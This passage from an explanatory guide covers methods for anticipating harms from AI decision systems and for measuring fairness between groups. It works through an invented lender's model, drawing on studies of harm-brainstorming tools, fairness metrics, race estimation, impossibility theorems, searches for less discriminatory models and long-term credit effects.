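The researchers then tested whether the type of bias affected which harms people chose. If it had no effect, differences at least as large as those found for applicants would still appear in about 7% of such surveys (*p* = 0.073). The *p*-values were 0.074 for developers, 0.097 for marginalised applicants and 0.408 for companies. All but the result for companies meet the researchers' 10% threshold, but none meets the usual 5% one. These figures are also not very reliable, because many harms received only a few answers and the test treats two choices by the same person as independent.

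A follow-up test looked for pairs of bias and harm that people had chosen more often than expected. For applicants, the test linked deployment bias to violence or harassment based on one answer out of 18. The researchers acknowledge that some people chose violence when the scenario contained none. A team can therefore reasonably use the hiring matrix as a source of questions to ask, but the matrix is a poor guide to which bias causes which harm.

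### Prompts, stories and past incidents

Other methods help people think of harms not on a prepared list. Buçinca and colleagues' AHA! also starts from an ethical matrix, but its columns describe the system's mistakes, such as wrongly accepting or rejecting someone, once or repeatedly. Software turns each cell into an unfinished sentence that addresses the reader as the person in that row. Online workers and GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the sentences.

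The researchers tried this on five systems, including one for hiring and one for loans. They collected 4,113 answers from GPT-3 and 98 online workers and judged only 7% of them meaningless or not really harms. For each group that the loan system might affect, the workers identified an average of 9.0 types of harm, GPT-3 identified 10.3, and the two together identified 13.7. The researchers did not compare the combined answers with an equally large set from either source alone, so some of the gain may come from having six answers to each sentence instead of three.

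Nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, then reviewed the results. All nine found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had not considered how being refused a loan could affect an applicant's mental health. But some worried that people using the tool would sort through hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up. The specialists also disagreed about whether a team should see the examples at the start or only after making its own list. Buçinca and colleagues recommend that teams make their own list first, so that they learn to do the thinking themselves.

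Farsight adds this kind of help to the software people use to write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about similar systems that went wrong and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. When users in the study worked on a program that detects abusive language, Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use it to screen job applicants. One user then realised that the program might misjudge some social groups more often and so undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

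Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. The employees listed the possible harms of an email summariser, practised with one of three aids, and then listed the harms of an article summariser without help. The 14 who had practised with Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used a simpler version of it listed 3.00 more. Those who had used a document combining the Microsoft guide with the taxonomy of harms listed 0.14 fewer, perhaps because the long document had tired some of them.

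Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe on average. The second task came soon after the practice, so the study does not show whether the effect lasts. The change in how participants looked for harms may matter more than the number they found. At first, most started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After practising with Farsight, more of them started by considering who might use the product and for what.

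Stories can bring out causes of harm that a list doesn't spell out. In participatory scenario writing, people from different groups write short stories about a technology's future effects. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) defines such a scenario as a story with a time and place, characters with their own motives, and a plot. One of the lender's customers might write about a market trader who repays her loan in cash at a shop every Friday. The shop forwards the money on Monday and the software records a default, so the next time she needs a loan she has to go to a payday lender. The story shows that someone could have prevented the harm at the shop or in the lender's payment records.

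*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) used scenario writing to study generative AI in the news media. The scenarios raised new themes, and the groups of participants differed in the harms they expected and the remedies they proposed. The characters' intentions also helped show how harms come about. However, a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable.

Language models can write such stories too. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) includes instructions for having a model rewrite a story as if a new rule were in force, such as one requiring publishers to help readers identify articles written by AI. The lender could rewrite the trader's story with a rule that lets applicants submit receipts. If the new story ends well, it shows how the rule is supposed to help, but it isn't evidence that applicants would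 know about the rule or still have their receipts.

Past incidents provide firmer material because they actually happened. The difficulty is to find the relevant ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a system that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and shows the five best matches. It calculates the relevance of each incident as

*σ*(*β*₁*m*₁ + … + *β*₈*m*₈ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*).

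Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature, such as the type of technology or the field of use, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of the two descriptions is *s*, the *β*s are weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest weight among the features, 1.178. A match on technology would raise an incident's score from 0.5 to about 0.76.

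GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's suggestion to that of a search based only on similar wording in 212 of 246 cases (86.2%). This figure measures a language model's preference rather than accuracy, and GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings that RiskLens learned from. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. For products that appeared after RiskLens's training data ended, the preference rate was 85.3%.

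Tang and colleagues then asked 21 graduate students and researchers to plan a risk assessment, use RiskLens and revise their plans. The participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. There was no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from making a second attempt. Participants also named considerations that RiskLens lacked, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the law of the country concerned. After the researchers added 13 features based on these comments, GPT-4o chose RiskLens in 91.4% of cases, up from 86.2%. But the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the new features may not account for the whole increase.

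### What experts, lay people and language models notice

Most of the nine specialists in Buçinca and colleagues' study began by considering the system's possible mistakes or principles such as privacy and fairness, but they still overlooked people outside the main transaction. One specialist had forgotten about the moderators who review abusive posts, and another said that teams easily forget the other applicants for a job. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* adds that assessments led by experts may miss effects on social behaviour and cultural differences. It proposes training language models on news coverage of AI's negative effects to fill some of these gaps.

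Lay people can contribute everyday experience. Across the five systems in the AHA! study, online workers gave more examples than GPT-3 of damage to reputations, legal trouble and demeaning treatment of groups. GPT-3 gave more examples of lost opportunities, poor service and reduced well-being. In the hiring scenario, however, the difference between the workers and GPT-3 could have been due to chance. The workers also needed more supervision. The researchers rejected about 40% of the workers' responses to each task and asked for new ones, but the workers still produced 63% of the answers that the researchers classed as not meaningful.

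Language models are quick and inexpensive, and newer ones would probably write better examples than GPT-3 did, but their value seems to depend on the subject. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people, in teams with or without AI help, listed the benefits and risks of two systems. The help improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but not of software for allocating donated kidneys. The researchers suggest that current AI may be less useful for tasks that require deep expertise.

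Some of the teams used a "Futures Wheel", in which participants write a development in the middle of a sheet and repeatedly ask what would happen next. The lender's wheel might begin with more refusals in one district. Residents then borrow from payday lenders, some fall behind, and their credit records get worse, so the lender's next model rejects even more of them. Other teams used an "empathy map", which records what a particular person sees, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues advise using AI only for hints while a team is thinking of ideas, and more when the team groups and refines them. Their participants also preferred to choose when to ask for help.

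A sensible order for the lender would be to have staff make their own list, then talk to branch employees and customers in the district, and only then ask a language model what is missing. The most important gap in the evidence is that none of the studies tested whether people who had been refused a loan or a job would notice harms that everyone else had missed. The ECHO respondents were mostly students, the AHA! workers came from an online marketplace, and the users of Farsight and RiskLens were familiar with AI.

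### Ranking the effects

A long list is useful only if the team decides what to deal with first. The lender might rate four of its possible harms like this:

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Can the lender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers in group B lose loans because of false records | High | High | Partly, but some will already have borrowed elsewhere |
| A wrongly approved borrower falls into lasting debt | High | Medium | With difficulty |
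| Loan officers lose practice in judging applications | Medium | Medium | Yes, but slowly |
| Applicants wait several days for an explanation | Low | High | Yes |

Turning these words into numbers and multiplying them can make the ranking of harms depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the team scores both severity and likelihood from 1 to 3. A severe but unlikely harm gets 3 × 1 = 3 and a moderate harm of medium likelihood gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the moderate harm comes first. If the team numbers the same three levels of severity 1, 2 and 5, the severe harm gets 5 × 1 = 5 and comes first, even though the harms are the same.

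Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, therefore recommend relying only on the order of severity when exact figures are unreliable. They developed an index, related to the Gini coefficient used to measure income inequality, that shows whether incidents of each type cluster at a few levels of severity or spread across all of them. A team with a dozen entries can manage without an index. It can rank one harm above another when the first is at least as bad on all three counts and worse on at least one, and discuss the pairs that this rule does not settle. The rule places false records above slow explanations. The team would need to discuss whether false records or lasting debt should rank higher, because the debt is less likely but harder to undo.

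People disagree widely about these ratings. In Wang and colleagues' study, three raters judged each of 989 harms. Their agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the raters had experience with responsible AI, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. RiskLens displays ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency that users can change, but its users reported less improvement in how they set priorities than in the range of risks they considered.

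One specialist in the AHA! study objected to severity scores and asked whose values they would reflect. Another wanted them because product teams cannot address every harm. A workable compromise is to have several people rank the harms separately, including some who might suffer them, and to record where they disagree. If loan officers consider a week's delay trivial and applicants consider it serious, an average rating would hide that disagreement.

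### The objection that the lists are speculative

Critics can reasonably object that anyone can imagine a harm, and that a tool that generates hundreds of them makes even a good project look dangerous. One AHA! interview supports this concern. The specialist imagined impressing an executive with a count of 700 legal issues, but such a count depends mainly on how many sentences the tool gave people to complete. The same specialist doubted that applicants' distress belonged on the list for a hiring system, since applying for a job is stressful anyway.

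The studies of ECHO, AHA!, Farsight and RiskLens counted the harms people listed, or assessed how plausible or useful the results seemed. None followed a system after its release to find out which of the listed harms occurred, so they do not answer the objection directly.

One reply comes from Boyarskaya and colleagues, who argue that a central obstacle to anticipating risks is a "failure of imagination". A team cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought of. On this view, a team lists a possible harm as a reason to look for evidence, and can remove it if the evidence is against it. Estimating how often a harm will occur is a separate task that needs data. The reply works best for harms that a team can check, such as false payment records, and less well for distant effects such as a decline in trust between neighbours.

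Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost and what it might prevent. Suppose the lender compares 200 recorded defaults with receipts. At 20 minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs about $2,000. Suppose also that false records would make the lender refuse 200 applicants from group B whose average chance of repaying is 85%. Their loans would have earned an average of 0.85 × $300 − 0.15 × $1,200 = $75 each, or $15,000 in total. The check pays for itself if the chance that it leads the lender to correct this problem is more than 2,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 13%. A smaller chance is enough if the lender counts the refused applicants' losses as well as its own profit.

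## Measuring differences between groups before release

Before releasing a trained model, a team can run it on past applicants and compare the results for each group. The team needs several measures because people mean different things when they call a lender unfair. One applicant may object that few people from their group get loans, while another may object that the lender refused them even though they would have repaid. Either complaint can be justified when the other is not.

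### Five measures and the complaints they test

In the table, a "good payer" is anyone who would repay, whether or not the lender approves them.

| Measure | Formula | Complaint it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ applicants | "Hardly anyone in my group gets a loan." |
| Adverse impact ratio | A group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | "My group gets loans less often than others do." |
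| True positive rate | Approved good payers ÷ all good payers | "The lender turns away more good payers from my group." |
| Precision | Approved good payers ÷ everyone approved | "The lender approves riskier people from the other group." |
| Calibration | Of the people with score *s*, a share *s* should repay in every group | "My score makes me look riskier than I am." |

Suppose the invented lender's model gives these results:

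| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved, would repay | 4,320 | 810 |
| Approved, would default | 480 | 90 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 1,280 | 590 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 1,920 | 510 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 77% | 58% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

Group B's approval rate is 45% and the other group's is 60%, so the adverse impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes US employment guidelines that generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, though the rule's legal weight is a separate question. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so to reach the threshold the lender would have to approve 960 of group B's 2,000 applicants, 60 more than it does now.

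The model approves 4,320 of 5,600 good payers in group A but only 810 of 1,400 in group B. At group A's rate, it would approve 1,080 good payers in group B, 270 more than it does. A manager who looked only at precision would not see this gap, because precision covers only approved borrowers, and 10% of them default in each group. Among refused applicants, 40% in group A would have repaid, compared with 54% in group B.

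To check calibration, the lender sorts people into bands by score and compares the groups' repayment within each band. It has to correct its payment records first, because the false defaults described earlier would hide the errors they cause in group B's scores.

Some real lenders use a test with the same weakness. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders look for discrimination. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the disparity between groups. A model that reproduced the false defaults in the invented lender's records would pass this test.

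Improving one measure can worsen another. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and gender to their reconstruction of an online lender's risk model would correct its calibration. The change would also lower Black applicants' approval rate by three percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points. US law does not allow lenders to use such a model, so the exercise was only an illustration.

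A real lender can calculate selection rates immediately and precision once its loans have ended. The true positive rate also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender would need to lend to a random sample of them, as described earlier. If it lent to 200 randomly chosen applicants from the 1,100 it had refused in group B and 107 repaid, the estimated true positive rate would be 58%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

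For prices and raw scores, lenders often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the average score is 0.72 in group A and 0.66 in group B, and the standard deviation is 0.15, the standardised mean difference is 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 0.4.

### Whether chance could explain a gap

If *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two selection rates, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ the numbers of applicants, and *r* the selection rate for everyone together, the usual test value is

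*z* = (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) ÷ √(*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*ᵦ)).

The lender approves 5,700 of 10,000 applicants, so *r* is 0.57. The denominator is 0.0124, so *z* is 0.15 ÷ 0.0124, or about 12. If the model treated the groups alike, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5% of tests, and would practically never reach 12.

With 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, the same selection rates give a *z* of only 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 23% of tests. The adverse impact ratio is still 0.75, but a single extra approval in group B would raise it to 0.83. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the US guidelines permit evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere.

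The small test does not show that the model treats the two groups equally either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 9-point advantage for group B to a 39-point advantage for group A, so the result is consistent with both no difference and a large one.

In very large samples, even a small gap between groups can be statistically significant. If 60% of 80,000 applicants in one group are selected and 59% of 20,000 in another, the difference is significant (*z* = 2.6) even though the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. For this reason, the testers Black and colleagues interviewed also asked whether a gap was large enough to matter in practice.

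The ratio of two groups' selection rates can mislead on its own. A lender that approves 5% of one group and 3.5% of another has a ratio of 0.70, but the gap is only 1.5 percentage points. A lender that approves 98% and 90% has a ratio of 0.92, but it refuses people in the second group five times as often. Reporting both selection rates next to the ratio avoids these misreadings.

### Small and overlapping groups

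As in the résumé audits, an average can hide a gap that affects only one subgroup. Suppose the lender's applicants and approvals divide like this:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,550 of 4,000 (64%) | 2,250 of 4,000 (56%) | 60% |
| Group B | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 45% |
| Both | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A test comparing women with men finds no gap. A test comparing groups A and B finds one, but doesn't show that the whole disadvantage falls on women in group B, while men in group B do about as well as group A.

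Checking every combination of five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands means testing 40 groups, some of which may contain only a handful of applicants. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect. The team can limit the number of tests by deciding in advance which combinations matter most.

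*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a test that depends on group size. For large groups, it uses a formula similar to the one above. For small groups, it uses a Bayesian method that simulates many underlying selection rates that are plausible given the data. If this kind of method starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the results for 80 and 20 applicants imply a probability of roughly 89% that group B's underlying rate is lower, and a little under 60% that the true ratio is below 0.8. These figures are more useful to a manager than "not significant" because they give a reason to collect more data rather than simply approve the model.

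### When nobody has recorded group membership

Many US lenders may not ask applicants for their race, so they estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group B. For someone with that surname who lives in the district from the earlier examples, home to 80% of group B and 5% of group A, the probability of belonging to group B is

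(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94%.

For someone with the same surname who lives elsewhere, it is 17%.

Analysts often count each person partly in each group according to these probabilities, which can make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender knows only applicants' addresses, and its model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B wherever they live. The district has 1,600 applicants from group B and 400 from group A, so the lender counts everyone there as 80% group B and everyone elsewhere as 5% group B. The approval rate is 48% in the district and about 59% elsewhere. The weighted estimates are 50% for group B and 59% for group A, a ratio of 0.86, so the lender would pass the four-fifths threshold although its true ratio is 0.75.

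Assigning each person to the more likely group gives a ratio of 0.81, which is closer but still too high. Weighting would give the correct ratio if the gap came entirely from where people live, because the model would then treat neighbours from both groups alike.

If the lender is willing to assume the opposite, that address makes no difference within a group, it can recover the true rates by solving two equations:

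0.80*r*ᵦ + 0.20*r*ₐ = 0.48
0.05*r*ᵦ + 0.95*r*ₐ = 0.5925

The solution is 45% and 60%. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) develops a correction called BIRDiE that similarly relies on surnames. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded details. That would be false if, for example, loan officers reacted to the surname itself.

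The choice of method affects the size of the gap measured in real data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that, for small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio, weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the race probabilities came from images. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) found that BISG's estimates were especially poor for Black and Hispanic people in mortgage data. However, the data were anonymous, so that test had to use neighbourhoods without surnames, which puts BISG at a disadvantage.

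A lender that finds a gap using race estimated by BISG should suspect that the true gap is larger, and one that finds no gap has weaker evidence than it may think. BISG does not estimate age or disability. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in developing tests for other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied.

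### Why some measures cannot all be equal

The invented lender's groups have the same base rate, which here means the share of applicants who would repay. Real groups often have different base rates, sometimes because of past discrimination, and an imperfect model then cannot make all the measures equal across groups.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests ran into conflicts between measures of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. The debate returned in 2016 over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with this label reoffended at similar rates.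 *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both statements could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of *N* loan applicants would repay. The lender approves a share *T* of the good payers, which is the true positive rate, and a share *F* of those who would default, which is the false positive rate. It therefore approves *NpT* good payers and *N*(1 − *p*)*F* defaulters. Precision, *P*, is the good payers' share of the total:

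*P* = *pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *T*.

If two groups have the same precision (*P*) and true positive rate (*T*) but different shares of people who would repay (*p*), they must have different false positive rates (*F*). With a precision of 90% and a true positive rate of 77%, the false positive rate is 20% in a group where 70% would repay and 8.6% in a group where 50% would.

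Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *x* the average score of those who would not. Suppose *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score must equal its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. This can be rewritten as

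(1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

The equation holds for both groups only if their base rates *p* are equal or if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. In the second case, the model predicts perfectly, giving every good payer a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

### What the conflict does and does not imply

The invented lender cannot use the theorem as a defence, because its groups have the same base rate and it is mathematically possible to equalise selection rates, true positive rates and precision together. A company that cites the theorem should first show that its groups' base rates differ, because faulty or missing labels can make equal base rates look different.

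When base rates differ, the theorem rules out exact equality, but the remaining gaps may be small. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a margin of error between groups and found many models that approximately satisfied the supposedly incompatible measures. For example, suppose 70% of one group and 60% of another would repay. With a true positive rate of 77% in both groups and precisions of 90% and 88%, the false positive rates are 20% and 16%, so all three measures are within five points of each other across the groups. The arithmetic does not guarantee that a team can train such a model, but Bell and colleagues also found examples in five real datasets. Such models were often easier to find when the organisation could select only a few people.

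A company can also apply different requirements to the scores and to the decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asks for calibrated scores and for equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay, can then differ between groups. If both groups had a true positive rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 20%, precision would be 90% in the group where 70% of applicants would repay and 85% in the group where 60% would.

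The theorem does not determine which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. They point out that the same limits apply to human decision-makers, so returning the decisions to loan officers would not avoid the conflict. A lender has reason to put the true positive rate first if it worries about refusing good payers, or to look harder at the false positive rate if it worries about trapping people in debt.

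Matsui Smola and Smola prove more broadly that if the data of two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness measures and still violate another one, even when base rates are equal. This is a good reason not to advertise a model as "certified fair". The result is less alarming in practice because they count every possible statistical difference between groups as a violation, including many that would harm nobody.

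### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A team that finds a gap can look for another model that does the job about as well with a smaller gap. US law sometimes expects firms to consider such alternatives. They often exist because models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. The invented lender might find this one:

| | Current model | Alternative |
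|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 4,800 (60%) | 4,700 (59%) |
| Approved in group B | 900 (45%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 5,130 | 5,130 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 570 | 570 |
| Profit | $855,000 | $855,000 |

The alternative costs the lender nothing, but it leaves some applicants worse off. It approves 90 more good payers from group B and 90 fewer from group A, which moves some of the errors from one group to the other without changing their total.

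A team can search for such a model in these steps:

1. Decide how much performance the business can give up, before seeing any group results. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds in use: within one or two percentage points of the current model, within its margin of error, or better than an earlier version of the system.
2. Divide the records into three parts, for training, choosing and final testing.
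3. Train many candidates on the first part, varying the random starting point, the sample of records, the inputs or the settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case, recommends trying different types of model as well.
4. Discard candidates that perform too poorly.
5. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest gap on the second part.
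6. Measure its performance and its gap again on the third part, which no earlier step has used.
7. Stop when another candidate is unlikely to help enough to justify its cost.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a rule for the last step. After *t* models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

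1 − ((*t* − 1)/*α* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

where *α* is the risk that the limit will ever be wrong. Multiplying this chance by the smallest gap found so far gives a cautious limit on the expected improvement, since a better model could at most remove the whole gap. With *α* at 0.05 and a smallest gap of 10 points, the limit is 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.1 after 1,000. The rule assumes that the team repeats one fixed random procedure, so it cannot show that new data or different inputs would not help.

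Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about used a narrower method called drop-one analysis, in which they removed one input at a time and retrained the model. With 30 inputs, this produces only 30 alternatives. A few lenders built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the original model's.

Lenders reported tolerating very little loss of accuracy. Some modellers rejected alternatives that scored 0.49 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. Two interviewees called this inconsistent, and one of them noted that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

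Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models, to avoid any suggestion that the models use it. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without being allowed to see the results of its bias test. Another institution gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, so that they could not work out applicants' demographics by trial and error.

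### How well the search works

Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about mortgages, incomes and employment status. The gap in selection rates between White people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points among models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. The computing cost about $165 in total, so expense is a poor reason not to search for a model with a smaller gap, at least when the models are simple.

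The results are limited evidence about real lending. Each model learned from at most 3,000 people, and models trained on hundreds of thousands of records would probably differ less. The mortgage data recorded whether a lender issued each loan but not whether the borrower repaid it. The study offers no direct evidence about hiring models, because predicting who has a job is different from choosing whom to hire.

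A small measured gap can also be partly due to luck. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true gap of 15 points, and the lender tests each on a new sample of 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The measured gaps would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The smallest would typically be 2.5 standard deviations below the true gap, or about one point. On new applicants, that model would have a gap of about 15 points. Testing all the models on the same sample reduces this effect, because their errors are then similar, but does not remove it.

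In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) repeatedly chose the model with the smallest gap between groups from 100 candidates, then tested it on data not used in the choice to measure how much of the improvement remained. They used two datasets, Adult, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, which is much smaller and covers creditworthiness. The table shows the change in the gap compared with the average candidate.

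| Type of model and what varied | Adult: change in gap (points) | Adult: how often the chosen model was really the best | German Credit: change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.53 | 73% | −0.19 |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.70 | 64% | −1.36 |
| Random forest, random starting point | −0.58 | 30% | +0.15 |
| Random forest, training sample | −0.96 | 37% | −0.61 |

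All the reductions on Adult were statistically significant, and the random forests performed slightly better than before. None of the changes on German Credit was significant, partly because the dataset was small and the gap was already narrow. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that some effort will almost certainly turn up a less discriminatory model. The German Credit results suggest that this claim is too strong for a company with few records.

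The chosen model was often not the best one on new data. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm just because it considered and rejected a model that later proved fairer. They also show why a court should not accept an alternative just because it scores well on existing records. A critic could write a rule that approves exactly the good payers in the old data and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. Their definition depends on whether a model can reasonably be expected to do well on people it has not yet assessed.

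There is a proof that finding the least discriminatory model can be too hard for any known efficient method. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because finding a model close to the least discriminatory one is much easier, at least in the idealised case where the firm knows everything about its applicants. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) explains that when a search finds no better model, there may be too little evidence that one exists, or the search method may be too weak to find it.

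Searching among candidate models cannot make up for bad labels, because the team measures each model's accuracy against those labels. The hypothetical lender's records wrongly list 140 good payers in group B as defaulters. If a model correctly predicted what all 10,000 borrowers did, its predictions would differ from the records in 140 cases, and it would appear to be 98.6% accurate. A model that reproduced the records exactly would appear to be 100% accurate. If the lender allowed a loss of at most one percentage point from that score, it would reject the model that was right about every borrower.

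## Forecasting what happens after release

A test on past applicants, or backtest, shows how a model would have judged people whose outcomes are already fixed. Once a company releases the model, the model's decisions start to change outcomes. For example, a loan improves the credit record of a borrower who repays and damages the record of one who defaults. Applicants respond too, perhaps by going elsewhere or by learning which answers raise their scores. Loan officers develop their own ways of reading the scores, and the lender's new decisions enter the records that train its next model. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of research on such effects, adds that the mix of loan applicants can shift with the economy or with who chooses to apply. A lender therefore has to keep checking for unfairness after its model passes its first test.

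### How a loan changes the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending decisions do to a group's credit scores. Suppose a share π(*x*) of the group has score *x*, the lender approves a share τ(*x*) of those people, and a loan changes their scores by Δ(*x*) on average. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*),

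where the sum runs over all scores. Refused applicants add nothing to it. In their simulation, the researchers assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. A borrower whose chance of repaying is *p* can therefore expect a change of 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is two-thirds.

The invented lender breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, while the borrower's expected score breaks even at two-thirds. A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying therefore loses the lender $75 on average but raises the borrower's expected score by about 19 points. Below two-thirds, the loan is bad for both of them. Liu and colleagues proved that when a lender needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to break even, and knows everyone's true chance, lending purely for profit cannot lower a group's average score,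 but a rule that makes the lender lend more can.

The 60 extra approvals calculated earlier would bring group B's selection rate to 48% and the adverse impact ratio to 0.8. The effect on the 60 borrowers depends on how many of them repay.

| Share of the 60 who repay | Repay | Default | Average change in credit score | Lender's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 51 | 9 | +41 | +$4,500 |
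| 70% | 42 | 18 | +7.5 | −$9,000 |
| 60% | 36 | 24 | −15 | −$18,000 |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.8 in every row, so the same correction can help or hurt. The lender might get the results in the first row if it corrected its payment records and approved good payers whom false defaults had pushed below the cut-off. It might get those in the last row if it only lowered the cut-off for group B until 60 more of the group's applicants were approved. This agrees with another finding by Liu and colleagues that when a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, requiring equal treatment helps the group in a wider range of cases.

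Even in the last row, borrowing would still raise group B's average score. The 900 people the lender already approves gain 52.5 points each on average, because 90% of them repay. Spread over all 2,000 applicants, the average gain would fall only from 23.6 points to 23.2. Liu and colleagues call a smaller gain like this "relative harm" and reserve "active harm" for cases in which the group's average score falls. Both terms describe group averages, so they don't reflect the losses of the 24 borrowers who each lose 150 points.

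The researchers also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for Black and White borrowers. Requiring equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, as it does for the invented lender, but not when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. At the higher cost, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends to fewer White applicants, and the rate it must match for Black applicants is lower. Requiring equal true positive rates did not lower the Black group's average in either case, but the researchers also proved that no single rule is best in every setting.

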